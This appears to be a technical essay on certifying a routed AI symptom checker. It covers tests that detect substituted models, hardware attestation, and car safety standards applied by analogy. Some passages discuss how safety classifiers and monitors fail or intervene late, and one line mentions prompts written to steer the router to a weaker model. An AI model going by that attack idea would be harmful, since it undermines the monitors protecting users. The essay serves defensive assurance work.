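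The test is much weaker if only some answers come from a substitute. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large model with answers from its quantised version. When the quantised version supplied 20% of them, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider.

Later methods try to catch partial substitution. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take one answer per prompt from the product and many from a local copy of the claimed model. They score each answer by how highly the local copy ranked its words, then find the percentile of the product's score among the local scores. If the models are the same, the product's answers should be as likely to fall near the 10th percentile as near the 90th. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the percentiles depart from that even spread.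 The method had more statistical power than the MMD test for the same number of requests. It also works with ordinary prompts, each sent only once, so a dishonest provider would have trouble spotting the audit and sending those prompts to the real model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, accounts for honest providers running the same model with different settings. It measures how surprising each answer is under a local copy of the claimed model and adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit calibrated on legitimate settings.

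With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the new method's power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 test conditions. On short answers, the MMD and rank tests had no power once the researchers recalibrated them for the same range of settings. The new method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 honest services. But in one condition it never detected 10% substitution by the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests. This gap is worrying for a certifier because routine pool changes replace one release with the next.

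The rank test and *API-TAIL* both need the claimed model's weights, so an outsider can't use them on Claude or GPT models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only access to a trusted service that offers the model. The researchers ask the product five simple questions, such as picking a number or colour from a list, 50 times each. Models give some answers more often than others, so they compare the product's answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the real model. They run a chi-squared test on each question and combine the results so that a large difference on one question can be enough to flag a mismatch.

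For the four models studied most closely, more than 99.5% of verdicts were correct, and an audit cost less than five cents. The method can also estimate how often a declared fallback model answered. In simulations where a substitute wrote half the answers, the typical error was about six percentage points with 250 requests and three with 1,000.

### Why a legitimate router complicates the test

These tests ask whether a single claimed model wrote the answers. In a routed product several models may do so legitimately, so an alarm may reflect only the routing that the maker has already declared. The auditor has to compare the product with the mixture that its router should produce:

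$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_m r(m \mid x)\, P_m(y \mid x)$$

$P_m(y \mid x)$ is the probability that model $m$ gives answer $y$ to query $x$, and $r(m \mid x)$ is again the share of queries $x$ that go to model $m$. The auditor therefore needs the routing rule and samples from every model in the pool.

The choice of questions matters too. The symptom checker would probably send "Pick a colour" to B every time, so 250 such requests would not show which model answers messages about chest pain. Miao and colleagues estimate a single share for all requests, but if the router works as intended, the share would vary with the kind of request.

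A better test uses the messages the auditor cares about. Suppose the certifier can call both models directly and finds that, for one chest-pain message, A recommends emergency care 98% of the time and B 70%. The complete product recommends it in 91% of 250 trials. The estimated share of answers from B is

$$\frac{98 - 91}{98 - 70} = 25\%$$

with a margin of error of about 13 points. A router with a fixed rule should send identical messages to the same model every time, so a share of 25% would suggest outages, used-up allowances or an experiment that the maker had not disclosed.

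The test works only if both models run with the product's own settings. Miao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol a neutral persona in one experiment and a long, neutral block of context in another. The test rejected it every time, even though the model was still GPT-6 Sol. The symptom checker has its own instructions, so its answers would probably not match samples from a model's ordinary API even if the maker hadn't substituted another model.

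Nor can a statistical test reliably identify the author of one harmful answer. Suppose A recommends home care for the chest-pain message 1% of the time and B 20%. The bad advice is then 20 times as likely from B as from A. But if B receives only 5% of such messages, the chance that B wrote this answer is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.20}{0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 51\%$$

Identifying a model from a single answer is about as reliable as guessing. Even with many answers, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which audited 24 services from unofficial resellers, treats a match with another model as evidence of a substitution, not proof.

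### Signed logs and hardware attestation

The investigator therefore needs the maker's log and a reason to trust it. A digital signature lets anyone check that a record came from the maker and that nobody has altered it since. The maker can also include in each entry a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code that changes if that previous entry changes. If the maker regularly sends the latest hash to the certifier, the certifier can tell if the maker later deletes or rewrites earlier entries. But the maker could still have signed a false entry, so a signed log doesn't prove which model ran.

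Hardware attestation can provide evidence about the model itself. The maker runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The hardware computes a hash of the software and weights loaded there and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer controls. If the protected software also signs each answer, a user can link that answer to a particular version of the model.

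Cai and colleagues measured how much attestation slowed a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced total output per second by about 3%, and users waited 16% longer for the first word. The slowdown could be different for a large model spread over many chips. Cryptographic proofs can verify a computation without trusted hardware, but they are far slower. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

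Attestation requires trust in the chip's manufacturer instead of the maker. A hash is useful only if someone has tested the version it identifies. The symptom checker's certifier could record the hashes of A and B in January. An attested answer in March would then show that B had changed, even if the maker had not announced it, but not whether the new B was better or worse. Attestation would reveal February's change only if the protected area included the router and the hash covered its threshold. It would reveal a hidden safeguard like Fable 5's only if the hash covered any code that rewrites prompts or alters the model's internal activity.

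Some reasons for a route also arise outside the protected area, where attestation cannot verify them. An attested router could prove that it sent the chest-pain message to model B because model A had not responded, but it could not prove whether A had broken down or the maker had switched it off to save money.

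## ISO 26262: how strictly to assure the router and each model

Before the symptom checker is released, its certifier has to decide how much evidence to demand for each part. The car industry has a detailed method for this in ISO 26262, its standard for functional safety, which means avoiding unreasonable risk from electronics and software that malfunction. The standard governs electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, so nobody can certify a chat product to it. It is useful here only as an analogy, because a car, like a routed product, combines parts of very unequal reliability.

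Carmakers follow ISO 26262 even though it is not law. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electronics industry, explains that most contracts with electronics suppliers require it. A German carmaker may also have to pay damages if it can't prove it used state-of-the-art methods. Assessors independent of the development team judge compliance. ZVEI adds that these assessors had no qualification scheme of their own, so the industry relied on their experience and reputation.

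### Rating the danger

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) starts with the item, meaning the system or group of systems that carries out a function such as braking. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024) points out that the standard dates from a time when braking and steering were separate systems, and that the item is harder to identify once central computers run the software for many functions. For the symptom checker, the item should be the whole product, including the router and the rules for outages and allowances, because all of them affect the advice a user gets.

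The next step is to list the hazards and rate each one on three scales:

| Factor | Lowest class | Highest class | Telling someone with a heart attack to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | S0, no injuries | S3, life-threatening or fatal | S3 |
| Exposure to the situation | E0, incredible | E4, high probability | E3 |
| Controllability by the people involved | C0, controllable in general | C3, difficult or impossible | C3 |

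The ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least strict, to D. (These letters are unrelated to models A and B.) The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result as long as none of them is zero. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means ASIL C, 8 means ASIL B and 7 means ASIL A. A lower total needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

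The exposure rating is E3 because urgent messages are 5% of the symptom checker's traffic, and the standard's guidance for cars uses E3 for situations that take up 1% to 10% of driving time. Controllability is rated C3 if fewer than 90% of people would react in time to avoid the harm. That rating applies here because many people who are told they can stay at home will do so. The severity, exposure and controllability ratings add up to 9, which corresponds to ASIL C. A prominent warning to call an ambulance if the pain spreads could reduce this to ASIL B, but the maker would need evidence that at least 90% of people act on the warning.

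Exposure ratings suit chat products poorly. If urgent messages fell below 1% of traffic, the rating would drop to E2 and the level to ASIL B, even though someone with chest pain would be in just as much danger. A cautious certifier would rate the hazard from the point of view of that person, who is already in an urgent situation, which gives E4 and therefore ASIL D.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines an ASIL as a level that specifies which of the standard's requirements and safety measures apply. ASIL D requires the strictest design, testing and review, but for software it sets no maximum number of failures per million uses, so the certifier would still need the numerical limit for urgent messages.

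### Passing the requirement down

The safety goal for this hazard is that the product must never tell someone with urgent symptoms that they can wait. Engineers then derive requirements for each part from this goal. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that a requirement inherits the highest ASIL of all the goals it serves.

Whether the router inherits ASIL D depends on what happens after it makes a wrong choice. Harm takes two failures: the router must send the chest-pain message to B, and B must give bad advice. But if nobody has assured B for urgent messages, the certifier has to assume that its advice will be bad. A wrong choice is then enough to cause harm, so the router inherits ASIL D.

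The maker can deal with this in two ways, which resemble two designs that ZVEI describes for car software. In a "Maximum ASIL" design, every part meets the highest level. If A and B both met ASIL D on urgent messages, it would not matter which one the router picked, and the router could be assured less strictly as long as it passed messages on intact. This corresponds to the worst-case failure rate of 0.69%, which holds for any router.

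In a "Mixed ASIL" design, B can stay at a lower level, but something has to stop it from endangering users with urgent symptoms. ZVEI notes that the mechanism separating higher-level parts from lower-level ones must itself meet the highest level. In the symptom checker, that mechanism is the router, including the rule that sends everything to B once a user's allowance runs out. This cost-control rule would therefore need ASIL D assurance. The maker would probably find it easier to exempt possibly urgent messages from the allowance, but the software that recognises those messages would then need ASIL D assurance.

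Without such a mechanism, ZVEI compares the software to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link.

### Freedom from interference

A strong part can also fail because of a weak one. The standard therefore requires freedom from interference, which *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*, by the automotive systems certifier exida, defines as the absence of cascading failures that violate a safety goal. In a cascading failure, one part's failure causes another to fail. exida distinguishes freedom from interference from independence, which is stricter because it also rules out a single cause making both parts fail.

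ZVEI lists three ways that pieces of car software can interfere with each other, and the symptom checker has a rough equivalent of each. One is through shared memory, as when A reads B's earlier suggestion of heartburn. Another is through timing. If A and B share chips, a surge of traffic to B could slow A down until the router treats A as out of service. The third is through communication. If the router cuts off the end of a long message, A may never receive the line about the aching arm.

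The maker can either prevent interference or detect it in time to limit the damage. To prevent the heartburn problem, it could show A only the user's messages and not B's replies, but a "yes" from the user might then be unclear without B's question. To detect the problem, it could run A both with and without B's replies and use the more cautious recommendation. That doubles the cost of the answer, which may be acceptable if the router rarely switches models.

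### Can two models share a requirement?

Decomposition allows two parts to share one requirement at lower levels. For example, an ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A. Each part must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent. If they are not independent enough, both keep the original level, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains. Decomposition reduces the work of developing each part, but ISO still requires reviews, audits and assessments at the level of the original safety goal.

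The symptom checker can't use decomposition as it stands, because decomposition requires redundancy and only one model answers each message. If that model makes a mistake, the other can't catch it. To use decomposition, the maker would have to send every possibly urgent message to both models and give the user the more cautious recommendation. The product would then give unsafe advice only when both models did.

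A fails on 1% of urgent messages and B on 10%. If the failures are independent, both models fail on

$$0.01 \times 0.10 = 0.1\%$$

of urgent messages, which is ten times better than A alone. But if B also fails on every message that A gets wrong, the rate is still 1% and B adds nothing. The certifier can find out which is closer to the truth by giving both models the same 3,000 urgent messages. A should fail on about 30 of them. B should also fail on about three of those 30 if the failures are independent, and on all 30 if A's failures are entirely shared.

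The real number would probably be well above three. Two language models may share much of their training text, and if that text mostly describes heart attacks as crushing chest pain, both may miss one that begins with nausea and an aching jaw. Even models with nothing in common would tend to fail together on vague messages such as "My left arm feels heavy", because those are hard for any model. In an ISO example, a system compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if their readings differ by 5°C or more. If both sensors drift in the same direction, the difference stays small and the system doesn't detect the fault.

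A pool change can destroy independence even if it improves the pool. Suppose the small model that replaces B in March was trained on A's answers, as small models often are. It might fail less often than the old B but repeat more of A's mistakes. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites work in which engineers checked the independence and diversity of redundant parts while the system was running, so that it could safely accept new components. A maker of a routed product could at least repeat the 3,000-message test before each replacement.

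Pairing A with a fixed rule might work better than pairing it with another language model. A rule that recommends emergency care whenever someone mentions chest pain is unlikely to fail in the same cases as A. But the rule can't meet the requirement by itself for symptoms that its author didn't list, so the maker could use decomposition only for the listed symptoms.

### Buying a model from someone else

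The maker of the symptom checker probably bought A and B from a company that had never heard of the product. Car suppliers call such a part a safety element out of context. A microcontroller is a typical example. Its developer does not know which vehicle it will go into, so they assume safety requirements and conditions of use, build the part accordingly, and list these assumptions in a safety manual.

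According to ZVEI, the buyer must check that the assumed requirements match those of the real system and that the conditions of use hold. If they don't, the buyer has to add safety measures or choose another part. A model's system card is the nearest thing to a safety manual, but the buyer has to work out many of the assumptions from the way the developer ran its tests:

| Possible assumption behind the developer's tests | How the symptom checker could break it |
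|---|---|
| The model runs with the developer's own instructions | The maker writes different ones |
| The model wrote all the earlier answers in the conversation | The router switches models partway through |
| The model has its usual thinking level and length limit | The fallback route uses lower ones |
| The version stays the same | The maker calls a general name that later points to a new version |

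The first row alone can make a large difference. Claude Fable 5 scored 38 points lower on long conversations about self-harm without the instructions from Anthropic's app.

A language model is only partly like an element out of context. The developer of a car component supplies a safety case showing that the component meets the assumed requirements up to a stated ASIL. A language model's system card reports test results but doesn't commit the developer to any level of reliability in medical triage, so the product's maker has to produce evidence of that reliability itself.

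Bought-in parts also come with functions that the buyer doesn't need. ISO 26262 allows these if the buyer can ensure that they stay off, for instance by monitoring which functions the software calls. Nobody can cleanly switch off a language model's ability to suggest a drug dose. The symptom checker can discard any reply that isn't one of its three permitted recommendations. This would stop a suggested dose from reaching the user, but a permitted recommendation that was wrong for that user would still get through.

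### Run-time assurance

All of this assumes the maker can assure the important parts. Run-time assurance is for systems whose most capable part is too complex to verify. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system, a simpler monitor checks for danger, and a switch hands control to a simple backup when necessary. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, so the complex controller does not have to be trustworthy. ASTM F3269 applies the same idea to aircraft. ASTM International first published this standard practice for drones in 2017 and later extended it to other aircraft.

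The monitor must act before it is too late for the backup. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. If the monitor checks every $\tau$ seconds and the switch takes $\delta$ seconds, the complex controller may stay in charge in state $x$ only if

$$\mathrm{Reach}(x,\ \tau + \delta) \subseteq R$$

where $\mathrm{Reach}$ is every state the system could get to in that time. Suppose a drone flies at up to 20 metres per second and the backup needs 40 metres to stop it. With a check every second and a switch that takes half a second, the drone could travel 30 metres before the backup takes over. The monitor must therefore switch when the drone is 70 metres from a forbidden area.

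A safety classifier with a fallback model has the same layout. It supports the same argument only if the classifier detects danger in time, the switch works, and the fallback model is safe from the moment it takes over.

Detection is the weakest of these. The drone monitor's 70 metres can be calculated from physics, but nobody can calculate the point at which a conversation becomes dangerous. A classifier learns that boundary from examples and can be much less accurate on unfamiliar ones, as Zhang and colleagues found. It is also often a neural network, the same technology that needed a trusted monitor in the first place. Classifiers can also intervene late. In one hacking test, Fable 5 had worked for 27 turns on average before its classifiers stepped in.

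The switch is ordinary software and much easier to test, but makers still have to test it. For example, the switch is broken if a retry button leaves out the request for a fallback.

Whether a weaker model is a safe backup depends on the danger. If the worry is that someone will misuse a powerful model, a weaker one is a reasonable backup, though it inherits whatever the stronger model has already written. In the symptom checker, B takes over when A breaks down, but B is ten times as likely as A to fail on an urgent message. This is backwards, because Simplex requires the backup to be the part that engineers trust most.

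A better backup would be a fixed message that tells the user the assistant can't assess their symptoms, lists the signs that call for an ambulance, and advises them to see a doctor today. Doctors can check every word in advance. The message is nearly as safe at the fifth turn of a conversation as at the first, although someone who has already read that they have heartburn may ignore it. It would also send many people with colds to the doctor. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that the standard was designed mainly for functions that are safe to switch off. Self-driving on a motorway is not such a function, but a chat assistant can usually stop more safely than the car.

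The maker could also use the fixed message when both models are working. Suppose a monitor screens B's answers to urgent messages and replaces the ones it considers unsafe. If B gives unsafe advice with probability $h$, the monitor catches a share $d$ of those answers, the switch works with probability $s$ and the backup is safe with probability $k$, then unsafe advice still reaches the user with probability

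$$h\,(1 - d\,s\,k)$$

With $h = 10\%$, $d = 80\%$, $s = 99\%$ and $k = 95\%$, this comes to about 2.5%. To get it down to 1%, the product of $d$, $s$ and $k$ must be at least 90%, so the monitor would have to catch at least nine in ten of B's bad answers even if $s$ and $k$ were both 100%. The formula leaves out false alarms, which add a little risk unless the backup is perfectly safe. The certifier also has to measure $d$ on answers that B actually got wrong, because a monitor with training similar to B's may miss the same mistakes.

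### What the standards offer for machine learning

The largest gap in the analogy is that ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. ISO states that it does not address a system's nominal performance, meaning how well the system does its job when nothing is broken. An outage of A or a truncated message is a malfunction. But when B mistakes a heart attack for heartburn, its chips may be working perfectly and its weights may be exactly those its developer trained. Other standards (SOTIF and UL 4600) address such failures without a fault.

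The standard's methods for checking software also suit handwritten code better than neural networks. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) noted that some of the standard's process requirements can't apply to machine learning. Branch coverage, for example, is the share of a program's decision points that tests have exercised in each direction. A handful of messages might exercise most of the branches in the code that runs a language model but reveal very little about the model's answers to other messages.

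In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) to fill this gap. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions in AI systems and adds guidance on AI that works as built but not well enough. It applies whether the AI performs the function itself or serves as a safety mechanism, such as a monitor. It also covers the period after release, with sections on collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and retraining and re-approving a model.

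Each project has to make its own assurance argument, much like a safety case, because the specification has no checklist for an acceptably safe model. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. The specification concentrates on machine learning, but ISO says it does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, the family that includes language models. It covers the vehicle's interactions with AI outside the vehicle, but not the development of that AI. If a car's assistant sent questions to a language model in a data centre, the effect of the answers on the car's safety could be in scope, but how the developer built the model would not.

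ISO plans to turn the specification into a series, starting with *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will contain definitions. A second part, registered as a proposal in March 2026, would set general requirements for any kind of AI. Work on a companion report, which the German standards body DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June.

UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) expected the third edition of the standard to appear in 2027 and to adapt the software requirements to machine learning. The timetable has since slipped. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* is still a second working draft, and *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the training company Omnex, gives the second quarter of 2028 as the publication date. Omnex still lists the validation of machine learning and run-time assurance among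 the gaps the committees need to fill.

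## SOTIF and UL 4600: arguing safety when every part works as built

ISO 21448, the companion standard to ISO 26262, deals with cars that can be dangerous even when nothing is broken. Engineers call it SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality". ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) lists some typical causes. A system may misperceive its surroundings, handle unusual inputs badly or make a decision that people did not expect. ISO notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

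SOTIF applies only to road vehicles, so for a chat product it is another analogy, though a closer one than ISO 26262.

### Harm without a fault

A functional insufficiency is a design weakness that can contribute to dangerous behaviour. It can be an insufficiency of specification, where the description of what the system should do is wrong or incomplete, or a performance insufficiency, where the system's technical ability falls short. A triggering condition is the specific feature of a situation that sets off the dangerous behaviour. In ISO's example, a car's automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The poor recognition is a performance insufficiency, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

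Suppose someone having a heart attack writes to the symptom checker, "left arm's gone a bit heavy, must have slept on it funny". The message is short and gives a harmless explanation for the symptom, so the router rates it as easy and sends it to B. B treats the explanation as correct and recommends rest.

The log for this answer would show the right router, the right model and no errors. The router has a performance insufficiency, because it can't recognise an urgent symptom described casually. B has one too, because it tends to accept the user's own diagnosis. The casual wording triggers both. The specification may also have a gap if the maker never decided what the product should do when a user plays a symptom down.

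ISO calls these multiple-point insufficiencies because neither causes harm without the other. The maker could prevent this harm by improving B, or by improving the router if A would have given better advice.

The maker also needs to know how often the trigger occurs. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, explain that SOTIF requires this estimate to allow for dependence between a situation and its trigger. Suppose 5% of messages are urgent and 2% of all messages play a symptom down. If the two were independent, 0.1% of messages would be urgent and play a symptom down. But people with alarming symptoms may be especially keen to think that nothing is wrong. If 10% of urgent messages play the symptom down, the true figure is 0.5%, five times as high.

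SOTIF also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, such as asking about a baby's fever when the product is for adults. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a system with no human supervisor has to enforce its own limits and respond safely if it is suddenly outside them. An "adults only" notice would not be enough for the symptom checker if a user mentions at turn four that the patient is six months old.

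SOTIF does not cover cyberattacks or deliberate abuse. The maker needs a separate security analysis for attacks such as a prompt written to steer the router towards a weaker model.

### Known and unknown scenarios

SOTIF sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The symptom checker has examples of each:

| | Known | Unknown |
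|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | B answers a message about crushing chest pain because A is out of service | B answers the heavy-arm message, which nobody has thought to test |
| Not hazardous | B answers a message about a runny nose | B gives good advice about a rare, harmless rash that nobody has thought to test |

Testing moves scenarios from unknown to known. If a tester writes the heavy-arm message and B recommends rest, the scenario becomes known and hazardous. It stays hazardous until the maker changes the product, for example by sending every message about an arm, jaw or chest to A. If the product then passes a new test with many such messages, the scenario becomes known and not hazardous.

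Testers can search for unknown hazards by varying the details of a scenario, systematically or at random. For example, they could write 30 urgent medical cases in four tones and three lengths, place each version both as an opening message and at turn five, and send them all to both models, producing 1,440 answers. These tests can reveal which wordings cause problems, but they don't show how often real users write that way.

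Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the areas represent numbers of scenarios, not amounts of risk. A maker could find and fix a thousand rare problems and still miss a common one that harms more people than all the rare ones combined.

Developers can evaluate known scenarios one at a time, but they must show statistically that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. ISO therefore separates the acceptance criterion, the level of risk people will accept, from the validation target, the test result that would support it. The symptom checker's criterion might be unsafe advice on at most 3% of urgent messages. Its validation target could then be no more than 11 unsafe answers to 610 independent urgent messages, which keeps the 95% upper confidence bound on the unsafe rate below 3%.

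In a routed product, scenarios can also move back from known to unknown. When the maker replaces B in March, nobody knows how the product now handles the messages B receives. The new model may recognise the heavy arm as an emergency, but it may also give worse advice about something the old B handled well. SOTIF requires carmakers to set up field monitoring before release and to reconsider the risk if their assumptions change.

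Koopman and Widen point out that SOTIF presumes developers can make their specification complete enough before release. They doubt this for a driverless car on public roads. It seems at least as doubtful for a product whose users can type anything.

### What UL 4600 requires

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was a principal contributor to another standard, UL 4600, which covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The standard is built around the safety case, an argument that breaks the claim that a vehicle is safe into smaller claims and supports the smallest ones with evidence such as test results.

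The standard lists many topics that a safety case should address, but it does not specify how to build the car, and it sets no pass mark. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. The safety case covers the whole "item", which includes outside services and support processes if safety depends on them. For the symptom checker, the item would include the hosted models, even if another company runs them.

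Koopman and Widen note that whoever writes the safety case also decides what "safe" means in it. The symptom checker's maker could therefore write a flawless argument for a limit on all messages together, which would show little about the urgent ones. The established car standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman (2025) criticizes that definition in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, describing it as "not dangerous enough to be recalled" and comparing it with choosing food because it isn't poisonous.

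UL 4600 requires a self-assessment and an independent assessment, but the independent assessor can be an employee of the company. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, on Koopman's Safe Autonomy blog, explains that this assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The substantive technical assessment uses experts from the development team. A company can therefore conform to UL 4600 without any outsider examining its product, so a buyer should find out who the assessor was. A company's own statement of conformity would not count as certification under the definition NTIA adopted.

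### Indicators that can prove a claim false

A safety case can be wrong from the start or become wrong as the world changes, so UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). Safe Autonomy defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. "At most 12% of urgent messages go to B" could be an SPI if the safety case relies on it. "B answered 67% of messages last week" is not one, because it has no threshold and no claim depends on it.

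A safety performance indicator (SPI) can disprove a claim but can't prove it. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can be false while its SPI stays within the limit, because the SPI detects only some of the ways the claim can fail.

Some SPIs are lagging, such as a count of users who had a heart attack after B told them to rest. Others are leading, such as a count of urgent messages that went to B, which can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Under UL 4600, a maker cannot rely on lagging SPIs alone.

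Leading SPIs are particularly useful when a safeguard hides a fault. Koopman gives the example of a car with two redundant computers, one of which crashes every ten minutes, although the engineers had assumed it would crash once a year. The passengers notice nothing as long as the other computer keeps working, but both will fail together much sooner than the safety case predicts. If the symptom checker had a monitor that screened B's answers, the maker should count how often the monitor intervened, as well as how often bad advice reached a user.

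Missed emergencies are hard to count because the product did not recognise them. For cars, Koopman suggests comparing redundant sensors. If two detect a pedestrian and the third does not, the third has probably made a mistake, even if the car behaved safely. The maker of the symptom checker could similarly send a random sample of B's messages to A in the background and have a doctor review every disagreement. That would not catch emergencies that both models missed, so doctors should also read a random sample of conversations in which the models agreed.

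### A safety case for the symptom checker

Suppose the certificate covers adults who describe their own symptoms in English. A short safety case might look like this, with doctors again judging which advice is unsafe:

| Claim | Evidence before release | SPI result that would show the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole product:** unsafe advice on at most 3% of urgent messages | At most 11 unsafe answers to 610 independent urgent messages sent through the complete product | Doctors find unsafe advice on more than 3% of urgent messages in use |
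| **Model A:** unsafe advice on at most 1.5% of the urgent messages it receives | Tests of A on urgent messages that the router chose for it, with the product's own instructions | Doctors find more than 1.5% in use |
| **Model B:** unsafe advice on at most 12% of the urgent messages it receives | Tests of B on urgent messages that the router chose for it, and on those it would get in an outage | Doctors find more than 12% in use |
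| **Router:** at most 12% of urgent messages go to B, including during outages and after users reach their allowance | The router's choices on a large set of urgent messages, plus tests with A switched off and allowances used up | Logs and doctors' reviews show more than 12% |
| **Handovers:** at most 2% of urgent messages come after a switch of model, with unsafe advice on at most 12% of those | Real conversations cut at the point of the switch, with each model writing the next answer | Logs show more than 2%, or doctors find more than 12% |

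The claims about A, B and the router concern conversations that have not yet switched models. The argument is that every urgent message goes to A without an earlier switch, goes to B without an earlier switch, or comes after a switch. Even if every rate is at its limit, the product gives unsafe advice on

$$0.86 \times 1.5\% + 0.12 \times 12\% + 0.02 \times 12\% \approx 2.97\%$$

of urgent messages, just within the 3% limit. The limits for A and B are higher than their expected failure rates of 1% and 10%, because a test is unlikely to show that a model meets a limit equal to its true rate.

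The heavy-arm message shows how this case could fail. Suppose the urgent messages that reach B are mostly casual ones like it, and B gives unsafe advice on 40% of them. The claim about B is then false. If the router sends B 10% of urgent messages, the product fails on about 4.9% of all urgent messages, even though A and the router both meet their limits. The test of the complete product should reveal this before release, with about 30 unsafe answers instead of the permitted 11, but only if the test messages resemble what users write. If the maker took them from a medical textbook, the product might well pass.

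The claim about the whole product has its own evidence because the argument supporting it could have a gap. Ratiu and colleagues propose extra monitors, called meta-SPIs, to look for such gaps. One raises an alarm when a high-level claim turns out to be false but none of the SPIs below it has crossed its threshold. Suppose doctors find unsafe advice on 4% of urgent messages while the SPIs for A, B, the router and the handovers all stay within their thresholds. The reviewers may have judged each part on the text it received, without noticing that the product had cut off the ends of long messages. The maker would then need to add a claim that the models receive the whole message.

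This case lacks an important claim, which is a limit on how many people with minor complaints the symptom checker sends to emergency care. Without that limit, a product that told everyone to go to hospital would satisfy every line of the table. Robotaxi companies had a similar problem, because their cars sometimes stopped when they could not handle a situation, which lowered the risk of a crash but could block emergency vehicles. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work.

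### When the product changes

UL 4600 requires the maker to reduce the risks from software updates. Ratiu and colleagues add that, when analyzing an update, the maker must consider whether the SPIs need to change too, and must link SPI data to the version it came from. For the symptom checker, this means going through the table after each change to work out which evidence still applies.

When the maker raises the threshold in February, B starts receiving harder messages, so the claims about B, the router and the handovers all need new evidence. The claim about A also needs checking, although A has not changed, because A no longer receives the easiest of its old messages and its failure rate may rise.

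When the maker replaces B in March, the evidence about B and about handovers no longer applies. The evidence about the router still applies only if the maker has not retrained the router to predict how well the new B will answer. The claim about the whole product needs new evidence after both changes. If the maker's chart of B's unsafe answers doesn't mark the replacement, good results from the old B could hide bad ones from the new B.

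### Objections to safety cases

Critics worry about confirmation bias, because the people who write a safety case start from the conclusion that the product is safe and may then look mainly for evidence that supports it. In *Safety Cases*, a discussion among engineers on the System Safety mailing list, one contributor replies that explicit safety cases help because they force people to consider exactly what their evidence shows. Much of the work that goes into a safe design shows only that the engineers tried hard. OpenAI's 5,000 hours of outside testing on GPT-5 is partly evidence of this kind, since the number of hours does not show how safe the finished product was.

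As another remedy, Ratiu and colleagues write down how each claim could be false and then look for evidence that it is. For the claim about B, a challenge might be "B accepts the user's own explanation of a symptom", which a tester could check in an afternoon. I expect this to work much better when the challenger gains something by finding a problem, which an employee auditing the paperwork may not. The certifier should therefore write some of the challenges and choose some of the test messages itself.

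A harder objection is that nobody can have good evidence about situations nobody has imagined. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, from the System Safety mailing list, discusses claims that an airliner has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident per hour. The limited flying before certification adds almost nothing to the confidence engineers could claim without it. Even that calculation assumes the aircraft and its use stay the same, which is normally wrong.

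Koopman accepts that a safety case can't cover everything in advance. He would have the maker include an allowance for unknown problems, then measure how often surprises happen. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, gives a rough figure. Suppose doctors review $n$ urgent messages and sort the unsafe answers by triggering condition, and $n_1$ of those conditions appear exactly once. The chance that the next urgent message will cause a failure through a condition nobody has seen is then about

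$$\frac{n_1}{n}$$

With 12 such conditions in 10,000 urgent messages, the chance is about 0.12%, well within a 3% limit. But fixing those 12 conditions may hardly reduce it. If each condition occurs in only one urgent message in a million, it takes about 1,200 of them to produce a rate of 0.12%, and the maker has fixed only 1% of them.

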